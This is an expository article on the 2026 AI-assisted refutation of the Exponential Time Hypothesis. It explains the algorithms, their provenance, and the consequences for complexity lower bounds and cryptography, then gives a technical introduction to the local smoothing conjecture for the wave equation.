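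Let S be the total number of bits in the strings. Brute force takes 2^S steps. A standard shortcut merges nodes two at a time, summing over the string between them. But when K is large, any order of merging eventually produces a node whose table has at least about 2^(4S/9) entries. So merging in a single order cuts the exponent by only a constant fraction, as the older 3-SAT algorithms did, and cannot refute ETH.

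Anthropic's algorithm gets around this by rewriting the sum as a combination of many networks, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, and merging each one in an order chosen to suit it. A square of four nodes is enough to show how this helps. Its top row is a and a′, with b below a and b′ below a′. Whether we merge the two nodes in each row or the two in each column, the diagonals a–b′ and a′–b still connect different merged nodes, so the tables have to keep both diagonal strings.

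Suppose that each string is a single bit. Let x and v be the copies of the first diagonal's bit at a and b′, and let y and u be the copies of the second diagonal's bit at a′ and b. The sum needs a test that equals 1 if x = v and y = u, and 0 otherwise. Define σ(p, q) as −1 if p and q are both 1, and as 1 in all other cases. Twice the test is then R + C, where

R = σ(x, y) · σ(v, u) and C = σ(x, u) · σ(v, y)

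if x + y + u + v is even, and R = C = 0 if it is odd. When x = v and y = u, both R and C equal 1. In each of the other even cases, one of them is 1 and the other is −1, so they cancel. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and v = 1, for example, R is 1 and C is −1.

In R, the top row contributes σ(x, y) and the bottom row σ(v, u). The only condition linking the rows is that x + y and u + v are both even or both odd. A merged row therefore has to keep one bit instead of two. The same is true of C for columns. The algorithm can merge the rows in the network that contains R and the columns in the one that contains C.

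Anthropic's version works with blocks of three bits and takes its signs from the multiplication table of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. It is a form of the classical identity that writes the product of two sums of eight squares as another sum of eight squares. Longer strings consist of many blocks. Each network that results has its own mixture of row and column terms, and that mixture determines the better way to merge the network.

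This helps even with four nodes. Let N be the number of possible strings on a connection. Merging in any single order takes at least N^4 steps, and so does any method that breaks the sum into products with one factor per table. Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude models, calculates that one round of the new construction takes about N^3.93 steps using the best current bounds on matrix multiplication.

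Recursion turns this small gain into a subexponential algorithm. Each level squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, which is 1/√2 in Anthropic's strongest version. After j levels, log K is 2^j times as large and the exponent per bit has fallen by a factor of √(2^j), so it is of order 1/√(log K). Since K can grow like a power of m, this produces the √(log m) in the bound. The extra log log n in the bound for variables comes from sparsification. Majdoddin proves that algorithms built on the same kind of grid can't reduce the exponent per bit below 1/log₂ K. A better identity could therefore at most replace the square root of the logarithm with the logarithm itself.

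Anthropic's provenance statement on Hexagon includes some of the information that OpenAI has not released. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. At three-quarters of a word per token, that would be roughly a hundred long novels. According to the Hexagon page, the paper is primarily AI-generated text, and humans understand "some parts" of it.

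In the same statement, Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. According to the companies, both models found their proofs on 16 October, ten days before either company published. If so, Anthropic's model can't have learned the argument from OpenAI's manuscript. No outsider has publicly confirmed the dates, but differences between the proofs also support independence. OpenAI's main text has no counterpart to the octonion identity, and Anthropic's recursion uses an exact identity where OpenAI's algorithm interpolates. OpenAI's appendix is closer to Anthropic's proof because it also uses tensor networks, but Majdoddin places it outside the class of algorithms that contains Anthropic's recursion. The identical bound is only weak evidence of a common source, because both proofs use sparsification to handle general formulas.

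### Simpler proofs

A proof that ETH is false can be simpler if its author gives up the best bound. Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali had both posted proofs of this kind by 28 October. That day, Fortnow praised them on Computational Complexity for choosing simplicity over the strongest result, and recommended starting with O'Donnell's paper. Both proofs are follow-ups to the companies' proofs, not separate discoveries.

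A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a proof that they call "elementary and self-contained". At 18 pages, it is less than a third as long as OpenAI's. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) quotes their account of using AI. They consulted ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal arguments, but say the main ideas were their own. Within five weeks, people had understood the result well enough to write their own versions of it, even if AI helped with some of that work.

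### What the formal proofs cover

OpenAI's formal proof covers exact counting. Its exponent, which contains (log log n)², is the same one the interpolation algorithm achieves for all k-CNF formulas. The formal proof is therefore as strong as the result in the manuscript's main text, but not as strong as the one in the appendix.

A formal statement about running time also has to specify a computer. Ordinary models, such as Turing machines and random-access machines, can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Raising 2^f(n) to a fixed power d gives 2^(d·f(n)), so a running time that is subexponential in one of these models is subexponential in all of them. The choice of model still matters for an algorithm that does so much arithmetic, because an unsuitable model could make the theorem worthless. A machine that multiplied and divided whole numbers of any length in one step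 could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, by packing an exponential amount of work into a few operations on gigantic numbers.

Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, examined the Lean statement the day after the announcement. In his note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He did not judge the proof itself, which Lean checks. Most of the note is about the enormous inputs needed before the algorithm would do anything other than exhaustive search.

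Anthropic also formalised its result in Lean, and Majdoddin's description indicates that this version measures time on a Turing machine. If the definitions in one formal proof were wrong, ETH would still be false unless the other proof also had a fatal mistake.

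## What the disproof changes, and what it leaves standing

ETH mattered mainly as a premise from which computer scientists argued, for 27 years, that other problems have no fast algorithms. Brunner and colleagues estimate that the literature contains hundreds, perhaps thousands, of lower bounds derived from it. Because ETH is false, these derivations no longer support their conclusions. Some of the conclusions are also false, but many could still be true.

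### How a lower bound followed from ETH

A standard derivation translates 3-SAT into Independent Set, the problem of finding a largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. Draw a vertex for every condition in every clause. Join two vertices if they come from the same clause, or if they contradict each other, as x and ¬x do. The formula

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

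gives a graph with nine vertices. Choose z from the first and third clauses and ¬x from the second and fourth. No edge joins any two of these four vertices, and they describe a solution: z is true, x is false, and y can be either.

Likewise, any formula with m clauses has a solution exactly when its graph has an independent set of size m. A solution makes at least one condition true in every clause, and picking one of these from each clause gives m vertices with no edges between them. Conversely, an independent set of m vertices contains exactly one vertex from each clause, because edges join all the vertices of a clause. Its conditions don't contradict each other, so some setting makes them all true and therefore satisfies every clause.

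The graph has at most 3m vertices, and the sparsification lemma lets us assume that m is at most a constant times n. An algorithm for Independent Set subexponential in the number of vertices would therefore give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. If ETH were true, Independent Set would thus take exponential time. So would Clique, which asks for a largest set of vertices all joined to one another, because swapping edges and non-edges turns either problem into the other.

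The disproof removes only the last step of this argument. The translation is still correct, so a fast algorithm for Independent Set would still give one for 3-SAT. But 3-SAT has a fast algorithm anyway, so the translation is no longer a reason to doubt that Independent Set has one. Nor does the translation produce a fast algorithm for Independent Set, because it turns formulas into graphs, and using the new 3-SAT algorithm on graphs requires a translation in the opposite direction. Fortnow made the general point on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their implications false. For each problem, one has to ask whether a 3-SAT formula can express it without too many variables.

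### Exact algorithms for NP-complete problems

Independent Set on a graph with n vertices can be written as a formula with only a constant times n variables. The formula has one variable per vertex, which is true if the vertex belongs to the set, and a clause (¬u ∨ ¬v) for each edge. A circuit that adds up these variables can check the size of the set, and describing its gates takes only a constant times n further variables. Independent Set therefore has a subexponential algorithm, and the old lower bound is false. Colouring a graph with three colours is simpler, because it needs three variables per vertex and no counting. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also lists Vertex Cover and k-Set Cover among the problems that benefit.

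The same paper explains the limits of this approach. Many graph problems require the chosen vertices to form a connected piece. A natural way to express this is to record each vertex's parent in a tree, which takes about log n bits per vertex, or n log n variables in total. The algorithm's exponent is then roughly n · √(log n) · log log n, which is larger than n, so trying all 2^n sets of vertices would be faster. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem as further examples. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, because the known translations into 3-SAT need too many variables.

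Max-kSAT is the problem of finding a setting of n variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible. In *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, Alman, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the new 3-SAT algorithm solves it in subexponential time when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n. This is not known to extend to the general case, because there can be about n^k clauses, every known translation to 3-SAT adds at least a constant number of variables per clause, and nobody has a sparsification lemma for Max-kSAT. For the general case, they use another method, found by ChatGPT, that takes 2^((1−ε)n) steps for some ε > 0 that depends on k. This is faster than brute force but still exponential.

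For problems like these, Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps whether a formula of length L is satisfiable, for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ruling out 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for 3-SAT on n variables, which several people had proposed as Weak ETH within days of the disproof. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute the hypothesis, but none of the new algorithms is that fast.

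Most of the old derivations still work from this premise, but give slightly weaker bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a graph with N = s² vertices, as happens for many problems on planar graphs. If an algorithm solved the graph problem in 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps, it would solve the formula in 2^(s^(1−2ε)) steps, contradicting SH. The table shows what each hypothesis rules out for some of the problems Brunner and colleagues examine.

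| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set or 3-colouring, n vertices | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph, n vertices | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three dimensions | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^O(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| Clique with one vertex per row of a k × k grid | 2^o(k log k) | 2^O(k^(1−ε)) |

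Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". The reduction techniques did survive. Erik Demaine, one of the group, had just published a textbook on such lower bounds with Bill Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, which Fortnow called "badly timed".

### Problems with a parameter

The last row of the table shows SH's main weakness. Brute force on the grid tries k^k = 2^(k log k) choices. ETH implied that this exponent was optimal up to a constant factor, but SH would permit an algorithm running in 2^k steps. Such logarithmic factors matter a great deal in parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on quantities such as solution size as well as on input size.

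Its central problem is k-Clique, which asks whether a graph has a clique of k vertices. Checking every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and fast matrix multiplication lowers the exponent to a smaller multiple of k. *Lower bounds based on ETH* (Pilipczuk, 2014) gives the classic corollary of ETH that no algorithm solves k-Clique in time f(k) · n^o(k) for any computable function f. To prove it, one divides the m clauses of a 3-SAT formula into k batches and creates a vertex for each way of satisfying a batch. Edges join vertices from different batches that agree on their shared variables, so a clique of size k gives a solution to the whole formula. Each batch involves at most 3m/k variables and so contributes at most 2^(3m/k) vertices. Raising this number to the power δk gives 2^(3δm), so an algorithm with running time n^(δk) for arbitrarily small δ would refute ETH.

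This lower bound is open again. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new algorithms are not known to solve k-Clique in f(k) · n^o(k) steps. The obvious way to apply them fails because it produces clauses that are too long. It describes k vertices with k log n bits and, for every two vertices without an edge, adds clauses that forbid choosing both. Each clause contains 2 log n variables, but the new algorithms need a fixed clause width. Splitting the clauses into short ones adds new variables for every missing edge, and there can be about n² missing edges.

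The same encoding leads to another replacement for ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the standard assumption of parameterized complexity, that no algorithm solves k-Clique in f(k) · n^c steps with the same c for every k. Suppose that an algorithm could solve satisfiability with clauses of unlimited width in time subexponential in the number of variables, p. The encoding of k-Clique has p = k log n. Once p is large enough for the exponent to be at most p/k, the algorithm would take at most 2^(p/k) = n steps, apart from polynomial factors. For smaller p, the time would depend only on k. k-Clique would then have an algorithm that the assumption rules out. The argument requires a way to compute how large p must be.

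So FPT ≠ W[1] still rules out subexponential algorithms of this kind for satisfiability with unlimited clause width. Molter recovers many other bounds from published reductions and proves seven new ones. In six of the new bounds, the exponent has the same form as under ETH. One of these six, for packing disjoint cycles in a graph that resembles a path, keeps the logarithmic factor. But ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so disproving ETH removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. The disproof also implies that M[1], a class contained in W[1] and built from satisfiability problems with few variables, equals FPT.

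Szeider proposes, and Molter also discusses, assuming directly that no algorithm finds a clique with one vertex per row of the grid in 2^o(k log k) steps. This k × k Clique Hypothesis implies both the old bound for k-Clique and FPT ≠ W[1]. It is the most useful replacement for parameterized problems, but also the most vulnerable to refutation, since an algorithm running in 2^k steps would refute it without affecting SH. A faster k-Clique algorithm from November, by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir, doesn't refute the hypothesis. According to Brunner and colleagues, it improves only the constant in front of k log k on the grid.

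### Edit distance and other polynomial-time problems

SETH had consequences for everyday computing problems such as finding the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that an algorithm running in n^(2−η) steps, for any fixed η > 0, would refute SETH.

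Reductions of this kind often go through Orthogonal Vectors. Its input is two lists of vectors of zeros and ones, and it asks whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates the connection with the formula

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ y₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬y₁).

The variables are split into two halves, the x's and the y's. Each setting of one half gives a vector with a 0 for every clause that it satisfies and a 1 for every other clause. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two settings together satisfy every clause. If y₁ were false too, the second vector would be (1, 1, 0). Both vectors would then have a 1 in the first position, so neither setting would satisfy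 the first clause.

With n variables, each list has 2^(n/2) vectors, and comparing all pairs takes about 2^n steps. An algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors that reduced the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9 would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps. Further reductions turn the vectors into strings only slightly longer than the lists, so the same improvement for edit distance would also give a faster algorithm for satisfiability.

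The disproof of SETH doesn't give a faster algorithm for edit distance, because the reductions go from satisfiability to edit distance. The near-quadratic lower bound for edit distance also follows from the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly quadratic time, which remains open. For n vectors of length c · log n, the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, which approaches n^2 as c grows. SETH also implied that no algorithm can beat n^k by a fixed power when finding a dominating set of k vertices, which is a set that includes or neighbours every vertex of the graph. The version of the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture for k lists still implies this bound.

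Conditional lower bounds can also rest on a different satisfiability assumption. Zhou uses a hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses get wider as the number of variables grows, so the guarantee of OpenAI's algorithm doesn't cover them. This hypothesis is new and rather specialised. An older, simpler candidate is that satisfiability with unlimited clause width has no algorithm running in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues note that this is still open. It also supports the edit distance barrier, because the construction with two lists works for clauses of any width.

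Without assuming any hypothesis, Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers need at least n^(k−ε) gates to handle k lists when the length of the vectors is a large enough power of log n. This evidence rules out only one kind of shortcut, because real computers are not restricted to such circuits.

### How safe the replacements are

Several such hypotheses have failed recently. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch wrote that three favourite hardness assumptions "had a bad month". Under the 3SUM conjecture, finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Under the APSP conjecture, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Gasarch credits Anthropic with algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. In November, the Hyperclique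 Hypothesis, a version of the k-Clique conjecture for edges that join three or more vertices, was also refuted. It had been another reason to believe that Orthogonal Vectors is hard.

Gasarch suggested adopting weaker conjectures, such as a lower bound of n^1.5 for 3SUM, "at least until AI gives" something slightly better. Gasarch's suggested replacement for ETH is that, for *some* c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. This is weaker than SH, which makes the same claim for every c below 1. Brunner and colleagues would fall back on a similar conjecture if SH fails. If that also fails, they would assume only that satisfiability takes more than 2^((log n)^c) steps for every c.

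Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, takes a more cheerful view, arguing that hypotheses were always markers of the frontier of what people could do and guides to which problem to attack first, not dogmas. By that standard, ETH was useful for 27 years, and its failure is good news for anyone who wants faster algorithms. This is a fair defence of the method, but people also used these hypotheses as reasons to stop looking for better algorithms, and those reasons now deserve less weight. Bart Jansen of Eindhoven University of Technology was more uneasy, and told reporters that the result makes one think about the future of mathematics, algorithms and academia as a whole, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

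### Nondeterministic time and P versus NP

One new theorem applies to all of NP. A nondeterministic machine may guess at each step, and it accepts an input if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. An ordinary machine can simulate T such steps by trying all the guesses, in 2^O(T) steps. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm does better for Turing machines with several tapes:

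NTIME(T) ⊆ DTIME(2^O(T · (log log T)³ / √(log T))).

The left side is the set of problems that nondeterministic machines can decide in T steps, and the right side is the set that ordinary machines can decide in the time shown. The standard translation of T steps into a circuit uses about T log T gates. With that many variables, the 3-SAT algorithm would save no time, so the result requires a translation that produces fewer variables.

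The saving is measured against the machine's whole running time, T, though, rather than the number of guesses that matter. To check a travelling salesman's tour, a machine has to read a table of about n² distances, so T is at least n², and the simulation takes far longer than the 2^n steps of the existing algorithm.

Proving P = NP would require a much faster algorithm. A polynomial running time n^c equals 2^(c · log n), so its exponent grows like the logarithm of n, while the new algorithm's exponent is only slightly smaller than n. Fortnow points out that even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps. This is because translating a problem into 3-SAT can lengthen the input by any fixed power. If 3-SAT took 2^(n^0.1) steps and a translation turned N bits into N^10 variables, solving the original problem through 3-SAT would still take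 2^N steps.

The failure of ETH implies nothing about P versus NP in either direction. It only rules out proving P ≠ NP by proving ETH, so 许 is too generous in calling the disproof an important step towards settling P versus NP.

### How large an input has to be

The new algorithms also make no difference to anyone who wants to solve a formula. If the hidden constant in OpenAI's best bound is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n). This fraction equals 1 at n = 2^16, or 65,536 variables, so there is no saving. For a million variables it is 0.97. (The figure of 0.71 given earlier comes from natural logarithms.) It falls to 0.5 at n = 2^256, roughly 10^77 variables, and to about 0.06 at n = 2^65536.

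OpenAI's algorithm also has to beat Hertli's bound for 3-SAT, which has an exponent of 0.386n, and not just brute force. With the same generous constant, it would do so only at about 2^560 variables. Nobody could write down a formula that large, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

The actual constants are worse. Szeider calculated from the manuscript's parameters when each version of the algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. The best version, in the appendix, is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. At 2^131071 variables the fraction above is about 0.047, so the bound's hidden constant must be at least 21 to cover an exhaustive search there.

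Anthropic's algorithm does better, but not enough to matter in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that it beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, or about 2^33219. People could probably lower all these thresholds by choosing parameters for that purpose, but the thresholds would have to fall by thousands of orders of magnitude before any computer could hold an input above them.

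### Cryptography

For the same reason, the disproof breaks no cipher in use. One can write the search for a secret key as a satisfiability problem, but the formula needs many thousands of variables for the intermediate steps of the encryption, in addition to the key's 128 or 256 bits. At that size, OpenAI's algorithm would search exhaustively through all the variables, which is far slower than trying every key.

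The theoretical foundations of cryptography are largely intact too. They usually require that no *polynomial-time* attack succeeds, and a running time of 2^(n^(1−o(1))) is far longer than polynomial. Cryptographers have also dealt with subexponential attacks before. The best classical methods for factoring large numbers have long had running times whose exponent grows roughly like the cube root of the number's length, and RSA users responded by choosing longer keys.

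The one real theoretical loss is the possibility that a function of n bits could be exponentially hard to invert even though a circuit with only a constant times n gates computes it. Finding an input that produces a given output of such a function can be expressed as a 3-SAT formula with a constant times n variables, which the new algorithms solve in 2^o(n) steps. Any scheme that relied on this exponential hardness needs a weaker assumption.

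Fine-grained cryptography is more at risk. It requires only that an attacker do polynomially more work than the honest users, for instance n² steps to their n. According to *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025), its appeal is that it might survive even if all current cryptographic assumptions were false, because it relies instead on popular conjectures about problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. The 3SUM conjecture was among the best known of these. Its failure affects such schemes more directly than the disproof of ETH does, although an algorithm running in n^1.9992 steps would leave most of a quadratic gap in place.

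## What the local smoothing conjecture says

The local smoothing conjecture is about the wave equation, the standard description of sound, light and small vibrations. In a space of d dimensions, a wave u(x, t) satisfies

∂²u/∂t² = Δu,

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the d space directions. The units here make every wave travel at speed 1. Suppose the wave is at rest at time 0 and has a known shape f. Its later shape can be far more concentrated than f, because ripples from many places can reach one point together. In the plain-language account that 杨 relays from OpenAI, such focusing can be extreme but is always brief, so at a typical moment the wave is much less concentrated. The conjecture gives the exact size of this difference.

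### Measuring concentration

The L^p norm of a function f is

‖f‖_p = (∫ |f(x)|^p dx)^(1/p).

If f has height H on a region of volume V and is zero elsewhere, its Lᵖ norm is H · V^(1/p). A larger p gives more weight to the tall parts. For example, a function of height 1 on a volume of 1 and a function of height 10 on a volume of 1/100 both have L² norm 1, but their L⁶ norms are 1 and about 4.6. The second function has the larger L⁶ norm because it is more concentrated. As p grows, the norm approaches the maximum height.

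A wave of frequency L rises and falls over distances of about 1/L, so differentiating it multiplies its size by about L. For example, the derivative of sin(Lx) is L · cos(Lx). Mathematicians therefore count a factor of L^s as s derivatives, where s can be a fraction. If the norm of a wave can grow by a factor of L^s, they say that the wave loses s derivatives. To bound the norm of the later wave, one then has to assume that the initial shape is s derivatives smoother than the later wave.

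For p = 2 there is no loss, because conservation of energy stops the L² norm from growing. For larger finite p, Peral and Miyachi found the sharp bound around 1980, according to Larry Guth's survey *Decoupling estimates in Fourier analysis* (2022). At any fixed time t between 1 and 2, a wave of frequency L satisfies

‖u(·, t)‖_p ≤ C · L^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p)) · ‖f‖_p.

The loss is therefore (d−1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. In one dimension it is zero for every p, because the wave splits into two half-height copies of f that travel in opposite directions. In three dimensions with p = 6, it is two-thirds of a derivative.

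### Averaging over time

The fixed-time bound has to hold even at the worst moment. Sogge noticed that an average over time satisfies a better bound, and conjectured in 1991 how much better. For every ε > 0 there should be a constant C such that

(∫₁² ‖u(·, t)‖_p^p dt)^(1/p) ≤ C · L^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/p + ε) · ‖f‖_p

whenever p is at least 2d/(d−1). Averaging over times from 1 to 2 would therefore regain almost 1/p of a derivative. The word "local" refers to the bounded stretch of time, and "smoothing" to the smaller exponent.

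The critical value 2d/(d−1) is 4 in the plane and 3 in three-dimensional space. At this value of p the fixed-time loss is exactly 1/p, so averaging should regain all but an ε of it. For p between 2 and the critical value, the loss is smaller than 1/p, and the conjecture is again that averaging regains all but an ε of it.

Beltran, Hickman and Sogge explain in *Sharp local smoothing estimates for Fourier integral operators* (2018) that the critical case implies all the others. The bounds for p = 2 and for the maximum height are easy to prove, and a standard technique called interpolation then gives the bounds for the values of p on either side of the critical one. In three dimensions, the conjecture therefore follows from one inequality for the L³ norm.

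### A wave that focuses

Both exponents come from one example, a spherical wave that collapses to a point. The wave has height 1 and frequency L, and it starts on a thin shell of radius 1.5 and thickness 1/L and travels inwards. The calculation below ignores constant factors, so the volume of the shell is 1/L.

At time 1.5 the whole shell reaches its centre and fills a ball of radius 1/L, whose volume is 1/L^d. Since energy is conserved, the square of the height times the volume is still 1/L, so the height at the focus is L^((d−1)/2). The wave crosses the ball at speed 1, so the focus lasts only about 1/L before the shell expands again.

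Because the focus lasts for a time 1/L, averaging the p-th power of the norm over time and then taking the p-th root gives L^(−1/p) times the norm at the focus.

| | Height | Volume | L^p norm | Norm for d = 3, p = 6, L = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1/L | L^(−1/p) | 0.316 |
| Focus | L^((d−1)/2) | 1/L^d | L^((d−1)/2 − d/p) | 31.6 |
| Average over time | | | L^((d−1)/2 − (d+1)/p) | 10 |

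Dividing the second norm by the first gives L^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p)), the growth in the fixed-time bound. Dividing the third by the first gives the same expression with 1/p subtracted from the exponent, as in Sogge's conjecture. In the numerical example, the norm grows 100-fold at the focus but about 32-fold on average over time. This wave reaches both exponents, so neither can be lowered.

The average in the table includes only the time at the focus. To see when that is justified, consider the moment when the shell has radius r. Its volume is r^(d−1)/L and its height is r^(−(d−1)/2), so the p-th power of its norm has grown by a factor of

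r^(−(d−1)(p/2 − 1)).

The average adds this up over all radii from 1/L to 1. If (d−1)(p/2 − 1) is greater than 1, the smallest radii dominate and the table is right. If it is less than 1, the focus contributes so little that the average stays close to the starting norm. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives the critical value, p = 2d/(d−1).

At the critical value, all scales contribute equally and the sum is about log L. In three dimensions, with p = 3 and L = 1000, the norm grows by a factor of 10 at the focus but only by a factor of about 2, the cube root of log L, on average. This average factor still tends to infinity with L, so the conjecture needs the ε, or something like it, at the critical value. The ε isn't needed for some larger p. Beltran and colleagues report that Heo, Nazarov and Seeger proved in 2011 that in four or more dimensions averaging regains the full 1/p when p is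 greater than 2(d−1)/(d−3).

The same example shows why the conjecture leaves out values of p below 2. For these values, the norm of a wave with a given energy is larger when the wave is spread out, so the worst wave starts in the small ball and expands into a shell. It remains a shell from time 1 to time 2, so averaging over that interval doesn't help.

### Many waves at once

The example shows that the conjectured bound would be the best possible, but a proof has to cover every wave, including those that focus repeatedly at different places and times.

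The shell can be cut into about L^((d−1)/2) wave packets, small discs of thickness 1/L and width 1/√L. Each packet travels in a straight line towards the centre and hardly spreads during one unit of time. Each has height 1, so when they arrive in step their heights add up to L^((d−1)/2), the same value that conservation of energy gave. For d = 3 and L = 1000, there are about a thousand packets, and each spends only about a thousandth of the time at the focus.

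A wave could have far more packets, arranged so that each one passes through K focal points and meets different partners at each. If the packets start out separate, the p-th power of the average norm, relative to the start, is K times as large as for the single shell. The conjecture would be false if K could grow like a fixed power of L, so it limits how often narrow beams with different directions can meet. This limit connects it to the Kakeya conjecture. Packets could also meet in smaller groups but more often, and those in each group may reinforce or cancel one another. A proof has to control all these possibilities together.

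This is a real danger, because in curved spaces such arrangements exist. William Minicozzi and Sogge constructed examples in 1997 in which the paths of the packets bunch together, and averaging fails to regain almost 1/p for all p below

- 2 + 8/(3d − 3) if d is odd,
- 2 + 8/(3d − 2) if d is even.

In three dimensions this threshold is 10/3, while the conjectured threshold for flat space is 3. Beltran and colleagues note that the curvature in these examples can be arbitrarily small. A method that still works when waves bend slightly therefore can't get below 10/3, so a proof that reaches p = 3 must use the fact that waves in flat space travel in exactly straight lines. In the plane both thresholds are 4, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

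### From 1991 to the proof in two dimensions

Sogge's 1991 paper contained a first partial result, for p = 4 in the plane. Averaging should regain almost a quarter of a derivative in this case, and Sogge proved that it regains some positive amount, without specifying how much. Gerd Mockenhaupt, Andreas Seeger and Sogge soon raised this to an eighth, half of the conjectured amount. Further progress at p = 4 was slow. Combining work of Terence Tao and Ana Vargas with a theorem of Thomas Wolff added almost 1/88 to the eighth.

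In 2000 Wolff proved the full gain of almost 1/p in the plane, but only for p > 74. Tao's survey *From rotating needles to stability of waves*, written around that time, described the conjecture as "far from settled". Wolff's method, now called decoupling, turned out to be more important than the range of p he obtained.

Decoupling begins by sorting the packets into about N = L^((d−1)/2) groups by direction. The packets in one group travel side by side, so a single group can't focus and its norm hardly changes. A decoupling inequality then bounds the whole wave u in terms of the groups u₁ to u_N. In the sharp form, with all norms taken over space and the times from 1 to 2,

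‖u‖_p ≤ C · L^ε · (‖u₁‖_p² + … + ‖u_N‖_p²)^(1/2)

for p between 2 and 2(d+1)/(d−1). By an elementary inequality, the right side is at most about N^(1/2 − 1/p) times the starting norm ‖f‖_p, apart from the factor L^ε. Since N is L^((d−1)/2), this amounts to a loss of (1/2)(d−1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives, exactly half the fixed-time loss.

Sogge's conjecture is that the loss is smaller than the fixed-time loss by 1/p. At p = 2(d+1)/(d−1), the fixed-time loss is 2/p, so the conjectured loss is half of it. Sharp decoupling gives exactly this half, which proves the conjecture at that value, and interpolation extends the result to all larger p. Decoupling isn't enough at smaller p. In the plane with p = 4, for instance, it gives a loss of an eighth of a derivative, while the predicted loss is almost none.

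Gustavo Garrigós, Seeger and Wilhelm Schlag improved Wolff's inequality, which lowered the threshold in the plane from 74 to 20. Jean Bourgain and Ciprian Demeter proved the sharp inequality in all dimensions in 2015, which lowered it to 6. In *On local smoothing estimates for wave equations*, Gan and Wu (2025) point out that mathematicians had reached the same exponent, 2(d+1)/(d−1), for the related restriction problem in the 1970s. They take the delay as a sign of how much harder local smoothing is.

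In 2019, Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang closed the gap between 4 and 6, proving the conjecture in the plane. They used a square function, which at each point and time is the square root of the sum of the squares of the groups' heights. This is the typical height the wave would have if the groups had random signs. They proved that the L⁴ norm of the actual wave is at most about L^ε times that of the square function. Packets can still reinforce one another at particular points, but over space and time together the wave is little larger than it would be with random signs. Decoupling uses only the norm of each group, whereas the square function also depends on where the groups overlap, and this extra information made it possible to reach p = 4.

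Mathematicians soon applied the theorem to other problems. *Nonempty interior of pinned distance and tree sets* (2025), for example, uses it to derive a bound for averages over circles.

### Three dimensions and more

A proof in higher dimensions looked much less likely. *The Work of Hong Wang* (2026) explains that the local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya and restriction conjectures in each dimension. It is therefore at least as hard to prove as they are, and for this reason Guth still considered it out of reach in higher dimensions in 2022.

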